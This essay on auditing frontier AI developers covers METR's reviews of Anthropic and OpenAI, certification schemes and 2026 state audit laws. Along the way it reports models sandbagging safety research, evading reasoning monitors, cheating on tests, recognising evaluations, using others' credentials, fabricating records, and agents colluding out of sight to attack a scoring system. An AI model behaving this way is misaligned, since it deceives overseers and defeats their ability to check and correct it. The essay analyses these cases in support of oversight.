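An OpenAI researcher quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* said the company had no evidence that Astra was being strategic. The model may have found the tasks suspicious but not wanted to refuse them openly. Whatever the reason, an auditor who used only the safety framing would have underestimated its ability at these tasks by more than a third. Anthropic's latest risk report also considers innocent and dangerous reasons for models to underperform in tests, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

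Incentives make under-elicitation worse. A developer wants the highest score it can get on the tests it advertises, but a low score on a test for dangerous capabilities may let it release the model sooner. An auditor could ask the developer to give the model at least the same tools, computing power and number of attempts in the dangerous-capability tests as in the advertised ones. If the advertised score came from a hundred attempts per problem and the score on a dangerous-biology test came from one, the biology result deserves much less weight.

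### One model, three measurements

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how a choice about scoring can decide a finding. METR measured the model's 50 per cent time horizon. The eWeek article *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can run. A model with a ten-hour time horizon succeeds at about half the tasks that take a skilled person ten hours.

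METR gave Sol a set of software tasks and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. Sol exploited faults in the test environment or broke the rules of a task to get a better score. METR had to decide how to count those attempts, and it published the results of all three options:

| How to count cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
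|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tests |

Each option is defensible up to a point. Counting cheating as failure follows the task's rules, but it may understate Sol's ability, since Sol might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success treats a shortcut as equal to days of software engineering. Leaving the attempts out avoids scoring them either way, but it removed all the data for several long tasks, from which METR can learn the most about a model this capable.

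Suppose a law required special safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 48 hours. The same auditor, using the same test runs, would conclude that Sol was exempt under the first rule but needed the safeguards under the other two.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models, based partly on the long-term trend in AI and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That judgment may well be right, but METR had to rely in part on results from the company it was assessing.

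Accountants face similar choices. A company that sells a three-year software contract could report all the revenue at once or spread it over the three years, and its profits would look very different. Accounting rules specify which method to use before the audit begins. AI evaluators could at least write down how they will count cheating before they see any results. They should also follow METR's example and publish the results under other counting methods, since a single figure of 11.3 hours would have looked much more certain than it was.

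### Where audit methods still work

Many claims by AI developers are about what the company did, and a good auditor can check these much as they would check accounts. Security controls are an obvious place to start. To find gaps like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms, the auditor could list every route to a model, pick some at random, and test each with a harmless request that should trigger the filter.

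Financial auditors trace sales in the books back to delivery notes to find invented sales, and trace delivery notes forward to the books to find missing ones. An AI auditor can do the same with incidents. It could pick 20 incident reports and check that the company fixed each problem, then pick 20 alerts from the monitoring system and check that each serious one led to a report. The second check matters more, because a company that wants to look safe is more likely to leave incidents out than to invent them.

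An auditor can also determine whether a developer ran the tests it promised, because that is a question about the past. The auditor can compare the company's safety policy with dated test logs and check that the tests used the version of the model that went on sale. If the policy requires testing before release and the logs begin a day after release, the auditor can see the problem without any scientific understanding of AI.

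Finding out who could overrule whom takes interviews as well as documents. An auditor could ask for every case in the past year where the safety team objected to a release, and check what happened next. If there were no objections, the releases may all have been safe, or staff may have learned that objecting was pointless. The survey at Boeing suggests that questioning staff anonymously could help an auditor find out which explanation is right.

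Some reviews involve both kinds of question. Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's alignment tests, which include tests for deception and for gaming the rewards used in training. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce will assess the scope and quality of those tests. Transluce can use records to establish the scope, including which behaviours OpenAI tests for and which it leaves out. To judge quality, it has to decide whether a good result means the model behaves well outside the test, and it faces the same scientific difficulties in doing so as OpenAI.

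A company can pass all these checks and still release a dangerous model if it ran every test it promised but those tests couldn't detect the danger. An auditor should therefore report its conclusions about the company's conduct separately from its conclusions about the model.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, might let an auditor identify misleading test results. If a model's internal activity shows that it has recognised a test, the auditor can give the result less weight or try to suppress that recognition.

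*Evaluation Awareness*, by hugobowne, reports that in about 29 per cent of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, the company's researchers found internal signs that Claude Mythos Preview considered it might be in a test. In 6.5 per cent of turns, this suspicion appeared only in the model's internal activity, while the model put it into words in just 1.1 per cent. An auditor who read only the text would have missed most of these cases.

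When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, including cooperation with misuse. Real users may therefore see more misbehaviour than the ordinary tests suggested. But Anthropic, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, offers another explanation. The model may spot misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test. If so, suppressing that thought would also weaken a defence that works in real use.

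The method has had some success where researchers knew the right answer. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in a test as it did with real users. The researchers knew about the behaviour because they had created it, but an auditor wouldn't know whether a frontier model had such a behaviour, or whether the adjustment had removed all of it.

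### Structured safety arguments

A developer can also write a safety case, a structured argument that breaks a claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. The claim that a model won't help anyone make a biological weapon might depend on the model being unable to, on filters that block dangerous answers, and on monitoring that catches people who get past the filters. An auditor can then challenge the weakest part instead of debating whether the model is safe in general.

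Safety cases are common in nuclear power, offshore oil and military aviation, and they can fail badly. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case should have identified the danger but was full of errors. The people preparing it assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and the independent adviser did not check their work properly.

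Anthropic plans to maintain several lines of argument in parallel, Business Standard reports. If two arguments each have a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1 per cent. But evaluation awareness could undermine more than one argument. Anthropic says its models may understand its monitoring better than it thinks, which would weaken the arguments based on monitoring and on testing. An auditor should look for such shared weaknesses before treating the arguments as independent.

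### Monitoring real use

Monitoring a model in use avoids the problem of artificial tests and catches changes that happen after an audit. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, in which AI agents with a lot of computing power try to provoke bad behaviour. According to Infobae, the adversarial audits found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task or fabricated records without telling the user.

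Monitoring works best for frequent, small failures. A company can learn from a thousand minor cases of fabricated records, but it can't wait for a pandemic to find out whether its filters work. Monitoring may also miss failures that leave no obvious trace, as OpenAI's monitors missed GPT-6.2 Astra's poor work on safety research. In some tests, Astra is also better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to the OpenAI document that thezvi quotes. METR had worried about this kind of change after testing Sol.

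### Are aviation and nuclear power better models?

Aviation and nuclear power are in some ways closer comparisons than financial audit, because engineers in both industries have to predict whether a machine will kill people. They plan for rare disasters and investigate accidents and near misses in detail.

Aviation regulators want a failure that would destroy an aircraft to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Testing alone could not prove this, because by the rule of three it would take three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 300,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of the parts. If a control system and its backup each fail once in 100,000 hours, and no single fault can disable both, they will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours.

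No one can do this calculation for an AI model, because it has no separate parts with known failure rates. A developer could attempt it for the safeguards around the model, such as filters, identity checks and human reviewers, if it could show that one request would not defeat several of them at once. Even aircraft makers get this wrong, as Boeing did with MCAS.

The most useful practice to borrow may be limiting how many people are exposed to a risk that nobody can calculate. Test pilots fly a new aircraft before it carries passengers. A developer could similarly give a new model to a small group of vetted users and expand access gradually while auditors watch the results. If careful monitoring found no serious failures in three million independent uses, the upper bound on the rate of such failures would fall to about one in a million for users like these. That bound would not apply to the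 people excluded by vetting, who may be the most likely to misuse the model.

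## Reading an audit report or certificate

Readers of an audit report or certificate rarely see the evidence behind it, so they depend on the auditor's description of the work. An auditor could truthfully report that a model had been used three million times without a serious failure, yet mislead most readers by leaving out that the developer had vetted every user.

### What an auditor should state

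Suppose an auditor has checked the filters meant to stop a model from helping with biological weapons. Depending on how the report presents each item below, readers could learn almost nothing from it or be able to use it.

| | Too vague | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and date | "The company's AI" | Model X and its filters, on five platforms, 1 to 14 April |
| Criteria | "Industry best practice" | Section 4 of the company's safety policy, January version |
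| Evidence | "Extensive access" | Settings and logs for four platforms; the company refused access to the fifth |
| Method | "Rigorous testing" | 3,000 prompts based on 60 scenarios, graded by two virologists |
| Confidence | "We are confident" | Moderate for four platforms; no conclusion about the fifth |
| Exceptions | None mentioned | Filters were off on one platform for six hours on 9 April |
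| Payment | "Independent" | $2 million from the company, fixed in advance |
| Control of the text | None mentioned | The company removed two passages; neither affected the conclusions |

Any access the company refused matters as much as the evidence the auditor saw. If the report mentions only "extensive access", the reader has no reason to ask the company what is on the fifth platform.

The wording of a conclusion can also show how thoroughly the auditor checked. International rules for assurance work outside financial accounts distinguish two levels. With "reasonable" assurance, the auditor states a positive opinion, such as "the filters ran on all platforms". With "limited" assurance, the auditor does less work and writes only that nothing came to light to suggest that filters were missing, which could be true even if the auditor had barely looked.

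### The expectation gap

The expectation gap is an old problem in financial audit. A clean opinion means that the accounts are fairly presented, to a reasonable level of confidence, but many people take it to mean that the company is sound and that nobody there is committing fraud.

The accounting researcher Brenda Porter traced this gap in 1993 to three causes, and each has a different remedy. Applied to a biological-weapons audit, they might look like this:

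- Readers assume that the audit covered stolen copies of the model, which no auditor had offered to check. The auditor should explain the scope better.
- The audit standard never required anyone to check the platforms that contractors use, though it reasonably could have. Whoever writes the standard should change it.
- The standard required that check and the auditor skipped it. Somebody should discipline the auditor.

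Auditors tend to blame unreasonable readers, since that explanation lets auditors change the least. With AI, there is at least as much reason to suspect the standards, because they are new and most were written for other purposes.

### What existing certificates cover

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. A certifier checks that the company has a policy, assigns responsibility, assesses risks and impacts, audits itself and has senior managers review the results. The standard lists 38 controls, and the company explains which it applies and why it leaves any out. A certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly follow-up visits.

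Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received this certificate from Schellman, the assessment firm that Desai runs. Four months later, the filters against biological weapons went missing from its contractor platforms. That doesn't show that Schellman did a bad job, because the standard requires a company to have a process for finding and treating risks but sets no limit on how much a model may help someone make a pathogen. A company could follow the process faithfully and still accept a risk that most people would think far too high.

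SOC 2 is an accountant's report on how a company protects the systems and data that its customers rely on. The report must cover security, and the company can choose to add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of its data processing. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period of months. OpenAI and Anthropic both have Type 2 reports for some of their products.

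A Type 2 report is a good example for AI auditors in one respect. It lists each control, the test the accountant ran and any exceptions, so a reader can see that, for example, 2 of 25 former employees kept their passwords for a week. But companies usually show the full report only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement, and everyone else sees a badge on a website. The accountant also doesn't test what the AI model can do. The report might be relevant to catastrophic risk if it covered the computers where the company stores its models, since good security there makes theft harder. Readers should check whether it does, because a company can limit the report to the products it sells.

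AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025, comes closer to testing the AI itself. It applies to agents that businesses sell or use, such as customer service bots, and requires new technical tests every quarter. It addresses data leaks, false answers and harmful output, and calls for safeguards against cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse. However, these tests and safeguards apply only to the certified agent. The same underlying model may be available elsewhere without the safeguards, and the model's developer may have a much stronger one that only its own staff can use.

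All three certificates have legitimate uses. For example, a hospital buying a chatbot cares about leaks of patient records, and SOC 2 addresses that risk directly. But it is a mistake to count them as three pieces of evidence that a developer's most capable model won't contribute to a catastrophe.

### October 2025: checking the company's answers

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports address catastrophic risk directly and contain most of the items in the table above. In each report, Anthropic argued that some risk was low, and METR judged whether the argument was sound.

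METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) concerned the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would act against people's interests on its own and so contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's argument covered nine ways this could happen, such as planting weaknesses in code or corrupting the training data of later models. It did not cover the risk of the models helping novices make biological weapons, so "low risk" here did not describe the models' overall risk.

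METR saw the unredacted report, a critique by one of Anthropic's own teams and sample data from earlier tests. It also asked the company to confirm a checklist of assumptions, for instance that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability. To test the answers, METR arranged to interview employees who had not seen them, but it had completed only one interview when it published. METR disclosed this, and that it could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the company's training had grown between models.

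Anthropic first wrote on the checklist that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This matters because a model under such pressure can learn to keep bad intentions out of its written reasoning. A signed statement can be wrong even if nobody lied, so an attestation deserves much more weight if the auditor followed it up.

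METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might have bad goals without ever writing about them, though METR thought this unlikely given the model's limited abilities.

An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor problems. The published version listed 3 and 9, largely because Anthropic had corrected its report in the meantime. The corrections improved the report, but they also meant that readers saw a milder review than the one written about Anthropic's first draft.

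### March 2026: a verdict that came after release

METR later kept the original faults visible by publishing two reviews. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned Claude Opus 4.6, METR reviewed both the 11 February version and a revised one that Anthropic sent on 3 March. It recommended that people read the review of the original text.

The evidence included five redacted passages and Anthropic's answers to METR's questions. METR again agreed with the overall conclusion, this time that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it had two major disagreements with the argument. METR said that Anthropic's tests of the model's goals might be unreliable because the model could recognise them as tests, and that the company had little evidence, mainly a small survey of employees, for an upper limit on what the model could do on its own.

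Anyone who read only the overall verdict would also have missed METR's rating of an underlying claim. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests, and METR answered "Uncertain" when asked, in effect, whether it agreed.

METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. It was sensible to use that evidence in March, but Anthropic did not have it when it released the model. The review is therefore stronger evidence that Opus 4.6 was low-risk than that Anthropic had good grounds for releasing it.

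Some of Anthropic's private answers removed doubts. For example, an automated scan for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power had failed on 4 per cent of the tasks, but staff had then looked over those tasks by hand. Other answers raised new doubts. Anthropic told METR that one of its sabotage tests had faults and that the model would probably score lower than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability it tested, but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected faults.

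### May 2026: right answer, inadequate evidence

In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR concluded that the company's report did not adequately support that claim.

The weak point was again a survey of staff. METR objected to its small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research on how badly people judge such things. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which can matter in a sample this small.

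METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on the company's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests suggested that the model could not do such research, and because nobody had reported the model automating a whole field since its release. Headlines saying that METR agreed with Anthropic or that METR found Anthropic's report inadequate would both have been accurate. A careful reader checks whether an auditor has endorsed the company's conclusion, its argument, or both.

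Anthropic drafted changes and METR reviewed the new version too, but METR again recommended the original review. One of METR's criticisms soon became more important. Anthropic had concentrated on AI doing all the research, and METR thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before then.

### August 2026: six days with the logs

An incident investigator has a different task, because the events are over and the developer may have records of nearly all of them. On 26 August METR published its *Brief independent investigation* of the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, for which three investigators had spent six days at OpenAI.

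They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board of their own, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed more at understanding how the test's scoring worked than at stealing the answers.

Even if the three had divided the 70,000 items among themselves, each would have had to read about eight a minute, eight hours a day, without a break. They relied heavily on AI tools instead, and METR's title accurately describes the work as "brief".

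The count of messages should be fairly reliable, since another team with the same logs could repeat it. The motive is harder to establish because the finding depends on how AI tools and a few people interpreted the agents' written reasoning, and on whether that reasoning reflected what drove the agents. An investigator can help readers judge such a finding by having people read a random sample of the messages and publishing how often the tool misread them. If the tool had misread 30 of 200 sampled messages about the attack, readers would know to treat its account of the motive with caution.

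### November 2026: the missing evidence

METR's largest assessment of Anthropic ran from August to 29 October. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, and whether anything was likely to slow it down.

Anthropic supplied test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, staff surveys and internal forecasts. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR also held about 15 interviews, which excluded the most sensitive topics, and Anthropic refused to provide relevant information in a few cases.

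METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with considerable uncertainty, and saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop the acceleration in the next 12 months.

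METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the public version of a report of about 100 pages. METR writes that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR was free to publish its main conclusions. It listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that the public would have to rely on its judgment more than was ideal.

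On the same day, METR published a shorter review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

The public had little chance of noticing this from Anthropic's August report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi praised the company for volunteering alarming details in the 186-page document, assuming it wasn't leaving out the worst. METR, which had also read the private version, found that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

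Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that publishing exactly what was driving the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis and new safety and security measures, and said the company was still weighing the redactions. He did not announce any change to Anthropic's research.

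The roadmap argument is serious, but it also justifies withholding information that a company would want to hide from its competitors anyway. It would therefore help to have someone other than Anthropic decide which passages the argument applies to.

### Who can change the text

Both companies have had some say over what evaluators publish about them. METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff required review and approval of its August 2025 report on GPT-5. Lawyers can check for trade secrets, but it is less clear why communications staff should need to approve an evaluator's findings.

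Two months later, METR submitted its review to Anthropic under a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic made no changes, and METR understood that the company was checking for leaks, not approving the conclusions. Under Anthropic's newer tiers, SecureBio needs approval to publish, but evaluators in the middle tier do not.

The grounds for removing material have varied as well. In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic marked each of its five redactions, attributing four to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR could therefore check these reasons, and it found that one passage marked as intellectual property was only commercially sensitive and that part of another could safely have been public. For the November assessment, Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public.

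A developer's power to redact a report is less worrying if the evaluator has a right to object. In 2025, Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on whether Anthropic's redactions were justified, whether they struck a fair balance with the public interest, and whether they affected any disagreement between the two. METR thought the redactions were reasonable but asked for a summary of some missing details about the models, and Anthropic added one. In November, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, but nobody outside Anthropic could overrule the redactions.

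OpenAI's terms for Apollo put more of the control earlier, by giving OpenAI broad grounds to withhold evidence from Apollo altogether. When a company redacts evidence that an evaluator has already used, readers lose only the means to check the conclusion, but when it withholds evidence from the evaluator, the conclusion itself may be wrong.

Even a short statement about redactions can be informative. In its pilot at four developers earlier in 2026, METR stated that no company had redacted anything important to the conclusions beyond what the report noted. Readers of that report could assess most of METR's reasoning for themselves, unlike readers of the November assessment.

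### What to conclude when the decisive evidence is missing

An auditor's conclusion is evidence even when the auditor cannot publish the best evidence behind it, roughly as a doctor's diagnosis is evidence for a patient who can't read the scan. The auditor's conclusion is stronger evidence the less often the auditor would reach it if it were false.

Suppose a reader begins by thinking there is a 30 per cent chance that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed. If it has, METR would report this 80 per cent of the time. If it hasn't, METR would mistakenly report it 20 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the reader should now believe it with a probability of

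(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38, or about 63 per cent.

The answer rises to 87 per cent if METR would make that mistake only 5 per cent of the time, and is 46 per cent if it would do so 40 per cent of the time. Unless readers have the full evidence, they can't judge for themselves how likely a mistake was and have to judge how reliable METR is instead.

There are some grounds for trusting METR here. It had criticised Anthropic's reasoning in May, so it was evidently willing to disagree with the company. Its team, thezvi notes, had not expected much acceleration, which makes confirmation bias less likely. METR was also able to publish one important measurement, which showed that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

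But that index mostly covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and it depends on unreleased models that outsiders can't test. As thezvi points out, one could still argue from the public models alone that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace.

METR said it was not confident in its latest view of the possible bottlenecks, because that view had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. The few items that Anthropic refused to provide might have changed it again.

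It is unclear whose interests this finding serves. It was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for a slower pace. But the company was about to sell shares to the public for the first time, and investors may like to hear that its research is speeding up.

A reader who only wants to know whether research at Anthropic has sped up can give METR's answer a good deal of weight. But predicting whether it will speed up further, or working out whether the same is happening at OpenAI, requires knowing the causes, and most of the evidence about them is in the missing pages.

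Anthropic could make those pages easier to trust without publishing them. It could let a second evaluator, chosen by someone else, read all 100 pages and state publicly whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions. It could also give each redaction an expiry date, since a training method that would help competitors in November 2026 may be common knowledge a year later.

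## Licensing auditors and acting on what they find

An evaluator that finds a serious danger can tell the company and, if its contract allows, the public, but it can't make the company fix the problem or hold back the model. It also can't stop a careless rival evaluator from approving the same model. Governments usually hold the powers needed to put bad auditors out of business and impose consequences on developers for bad findings.

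Developers can dismiss their auditors, but they have more reason to dismiss a strict auditor than a careless one. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Anthropic's comparison of METR with bank supervisors. Banks act on their supervisors' findings because serious government penalties back them up, and METR has no such backing.

### What the laws and bills require

Illinois was the first state to require audits of frontier AI developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, passed the state House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, and annual audits begin in 2028. It applies to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. California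 and New York have similar laws on publishing safety policies and reporting incidents, but Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that neither requires an audit.

On 9 September 2026 California's governor signed two bills on AI auditors. Under SB 813, a state agency will designate independent verification organisations (IVOs). AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from selling or carrying out AI audits. Connecticut has a pilot in which its consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Virginia's HB 797 so far only orders a study. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, a legislative commission will recommend how to license auditors, and legislators could have a bill to consider in early 2027.

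The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire licensed IVOs. It was introduced in the House in July, AI Frontiers reports. Congress had not passed it by early December, and it will have to be reintroduced if it is still pending when the new Congress begins in January.

The European Union relies on a code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding, and companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act.

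| | Who is audited | Who approves auditors | Payment and conflicts | Who sees the results | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, every year | No licensing scheme | Developer hires an independent auditor | Public gets a summary, regulators a redacted report | Civil penalties if the company broke the law |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody has to be | State agency designates IVOs; all AI auditors must register | Market-rate fees allowed, but not fees that depend on the result | IVOs report their methods and funding to the state, not each finding | A court may consider the audit in a lawsuit |
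| Connecticut pilot | Companies that want a certificate | State department, up to five IVOs | Developers typically choose and pay | A court, if the company relies on its certificate | No certificate to rely on |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The largest frontier developers | IVOs need a licence | Developers typically choose and pay | Federal overseers | Overseers hear of it from the IVO |
| EU code of practice | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" | No licence, but the code sets qualifications | Developer appoints independent evaluators | The EU's AI Office; the public gets summaries where needed | Under the AI Act, fines or withdrawal of the model |

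No row in the table has every feature. Illinois requires audits but does not license auditors, and California does the reverse. A developer large enough to be covered by the Illinois law could combine the two fairly well by hiring a California-licensed IVO, but neither state requires this.

An Illinois auditor checks whether the company follows its own published safety framework, whether its controls work, and whether there are material gaps, according to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*. The audit's usefulness depends on the framework. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and keeps a separate policy that it treats as the real one. A company that did the same in Illinois could pass its audit on the legal document while breaking the policy its staff work from. An auditor might catch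 this by interpreting the duty to look for material gaps broadly.

The penalties may be too small to matter. Tech Jacks Solutions puts the maximum at $3 million per violation but cautions that this figure needs checking against the law's text. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about half an hour. The EU can fine a model's developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue, which would be $1.5 billion for the same company.

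The weakness of the European approach is its exceptions. A signatory can skip outside evaluation if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed, and the company itself initially makes that judgement. It can also go ahead without an evaluator if it searched early enough, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. This second exception is realistic because few qualified groups exist, but a developer could also use it after offering terms that put qualified evaluators off.

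### How California's bill lost its liability shield

SB 813 began as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. In 2025 legislators replaced the text with a plan backed by Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes private verifiers, and then amended it repeatedly. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the successive versions, which treat a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI model in three different ways:

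- At first, a certificate was an affirmative defence. A developer could escape liability by showing that a state-designated private body had certified the model at the time of the injury.
- A later version made the certificate a rebuttable presumption. The court would assume that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the victim would have to prove otherwise.
- In the enacted law, an audit that followed an approved standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A jury can hear about it along with everything else.

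AI Frontiers wrote that the bill had failed. The liability shield did fail, but a law passed without it.

The remaining provisions are mostly instructions to the Government Operations Agency. By January 2028, the agency must write criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. It must also convene working groups on standards, with members including AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It must consider existing standards, including those that AI developers publish. An IVO may redact its annual report, but it must describe and justify each redaction and keep the full version for five years. This redaction rule is better than what most evaluators have obtained from developers, but it covers the IVO's report about itself and not its audits.

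The law leaves open whether industry's standards or the state's own will dominate. The governor's expert advisers recommended in November that the state set the baseline, and the agency could do so under SB 813 as written. Making the baseline mandatory would require further legislation, because no developer has to hire an IVO under the law.

### Should a certificate protect a developer in court?

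A liability shield rewards companies that volunteer for certification, as Ball intends, and also gives them some legal certainty. "Reasonable care" has no settled meaning for a frontier model, and a jury may decide whether a company took it years later, knowing how things turned out.

Suppose, as a rough example, that a developer faces a $100 million claim and has a 40 per cent chance of losing, so its expected cost is $40 million. A certificate that works as a complete defence is worth the full $40 million to the developer. If the certificate instead creates a presumption that cuts the chance of losing to 20 per cent, it is worth $20 million. If it only helps persuade the jury, cutting the chance to 35 per cent, it is worth $5 million.

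A bigger reward attracts more companies, but it also gives each of them more reason to look for a lenient certifier, because the reward is the same whether or not the audit was thorough. The $40 million is also money that the victims lose.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal approval of a high-risk medical device blocks many lawsuits under state law. The Food and Drug Administration spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing each application for such approval. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had refused the same protection to a device that the agency had cleared as equivalent to an older one, a process that took about 20 hours. The Court was interpreting a statute, not designing a policy, but the results also make sense as policy. If a certificate is going to take away somebody's right to sue, the review behind it should be far deeper than anything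 IVOs do today, and a public agency should probably do it.

Anthropic and its critics in the Trump camp have ended up close to each other on whether complying with regulation should shield AI companies from liability. In September David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of wanting an approval process that "supersedes product liability", in a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a passage quoted by thezvi that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability. They still disagree about whether lawsuits are enough. Amodei thinks they aren't, and for the worst risks he must be right, since a company can't compensate the victims of a pandemic.

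The case for a liability shield is weakest where audits are compulsory. Illinois requires large developers to be audited, so it doesn't need to offer them a shield as an incentive to take part.

### Removing a bad auditor

SB 813 gives the agency six things to consider before suspending or removing an IVO: failure to follow standards, misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records, conduct that casts doubt on its integrity or competence, and lapses in cybersecurity. But the agency first has to find out that something went wrong, and the law doesn't require it to repeat or inspect any audits. The annual reports will describe an IVO's methods and funding without showing whether its conclusions were right.

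The PCAOB's inspections and Gujarat's repeat visits both dealt with this by rechecking finished work. The agency could do the same with a modest budget. If it had another team redo one audit in five, chosen at random, an IVO that did five audits a year would have about a two-in-three chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of facing at least one repeat. The second team would need the same access as the first, so the agency would have to make developers agree to this before the original audit started.

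Removal must also have serious consequences for the auditor. An auditor that lost its IVO status would lose a mark of expertise, but it could presumably go on auditing as long as it stayed on AB 1405's register. Removal from the register would end its business in California. CIO Dive reports that the register comes with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. If the state enforces them, these standards will do more than the IVO scheme to keep bad auditors out.

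Illinois has no licence to take away. A developer there could hire the auditor that another company had just dismissed for incompetence.

### Making a bad finding matter

The mildest consequence of a bad audit finding is publicity, which works on companies that worry about their reputation. Orders to fix the problem are more severe, and fines more severe still. Only the power to block or reverse a release deals directly with a dangerous model, and proposals differ mainly in who has to go to court.

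Anthropic's draft federal bill puts that burden on the government. *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (Neely, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to block a model that posed an imminent risk of 50 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said an independent evaluator's assessment would have to support the request, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

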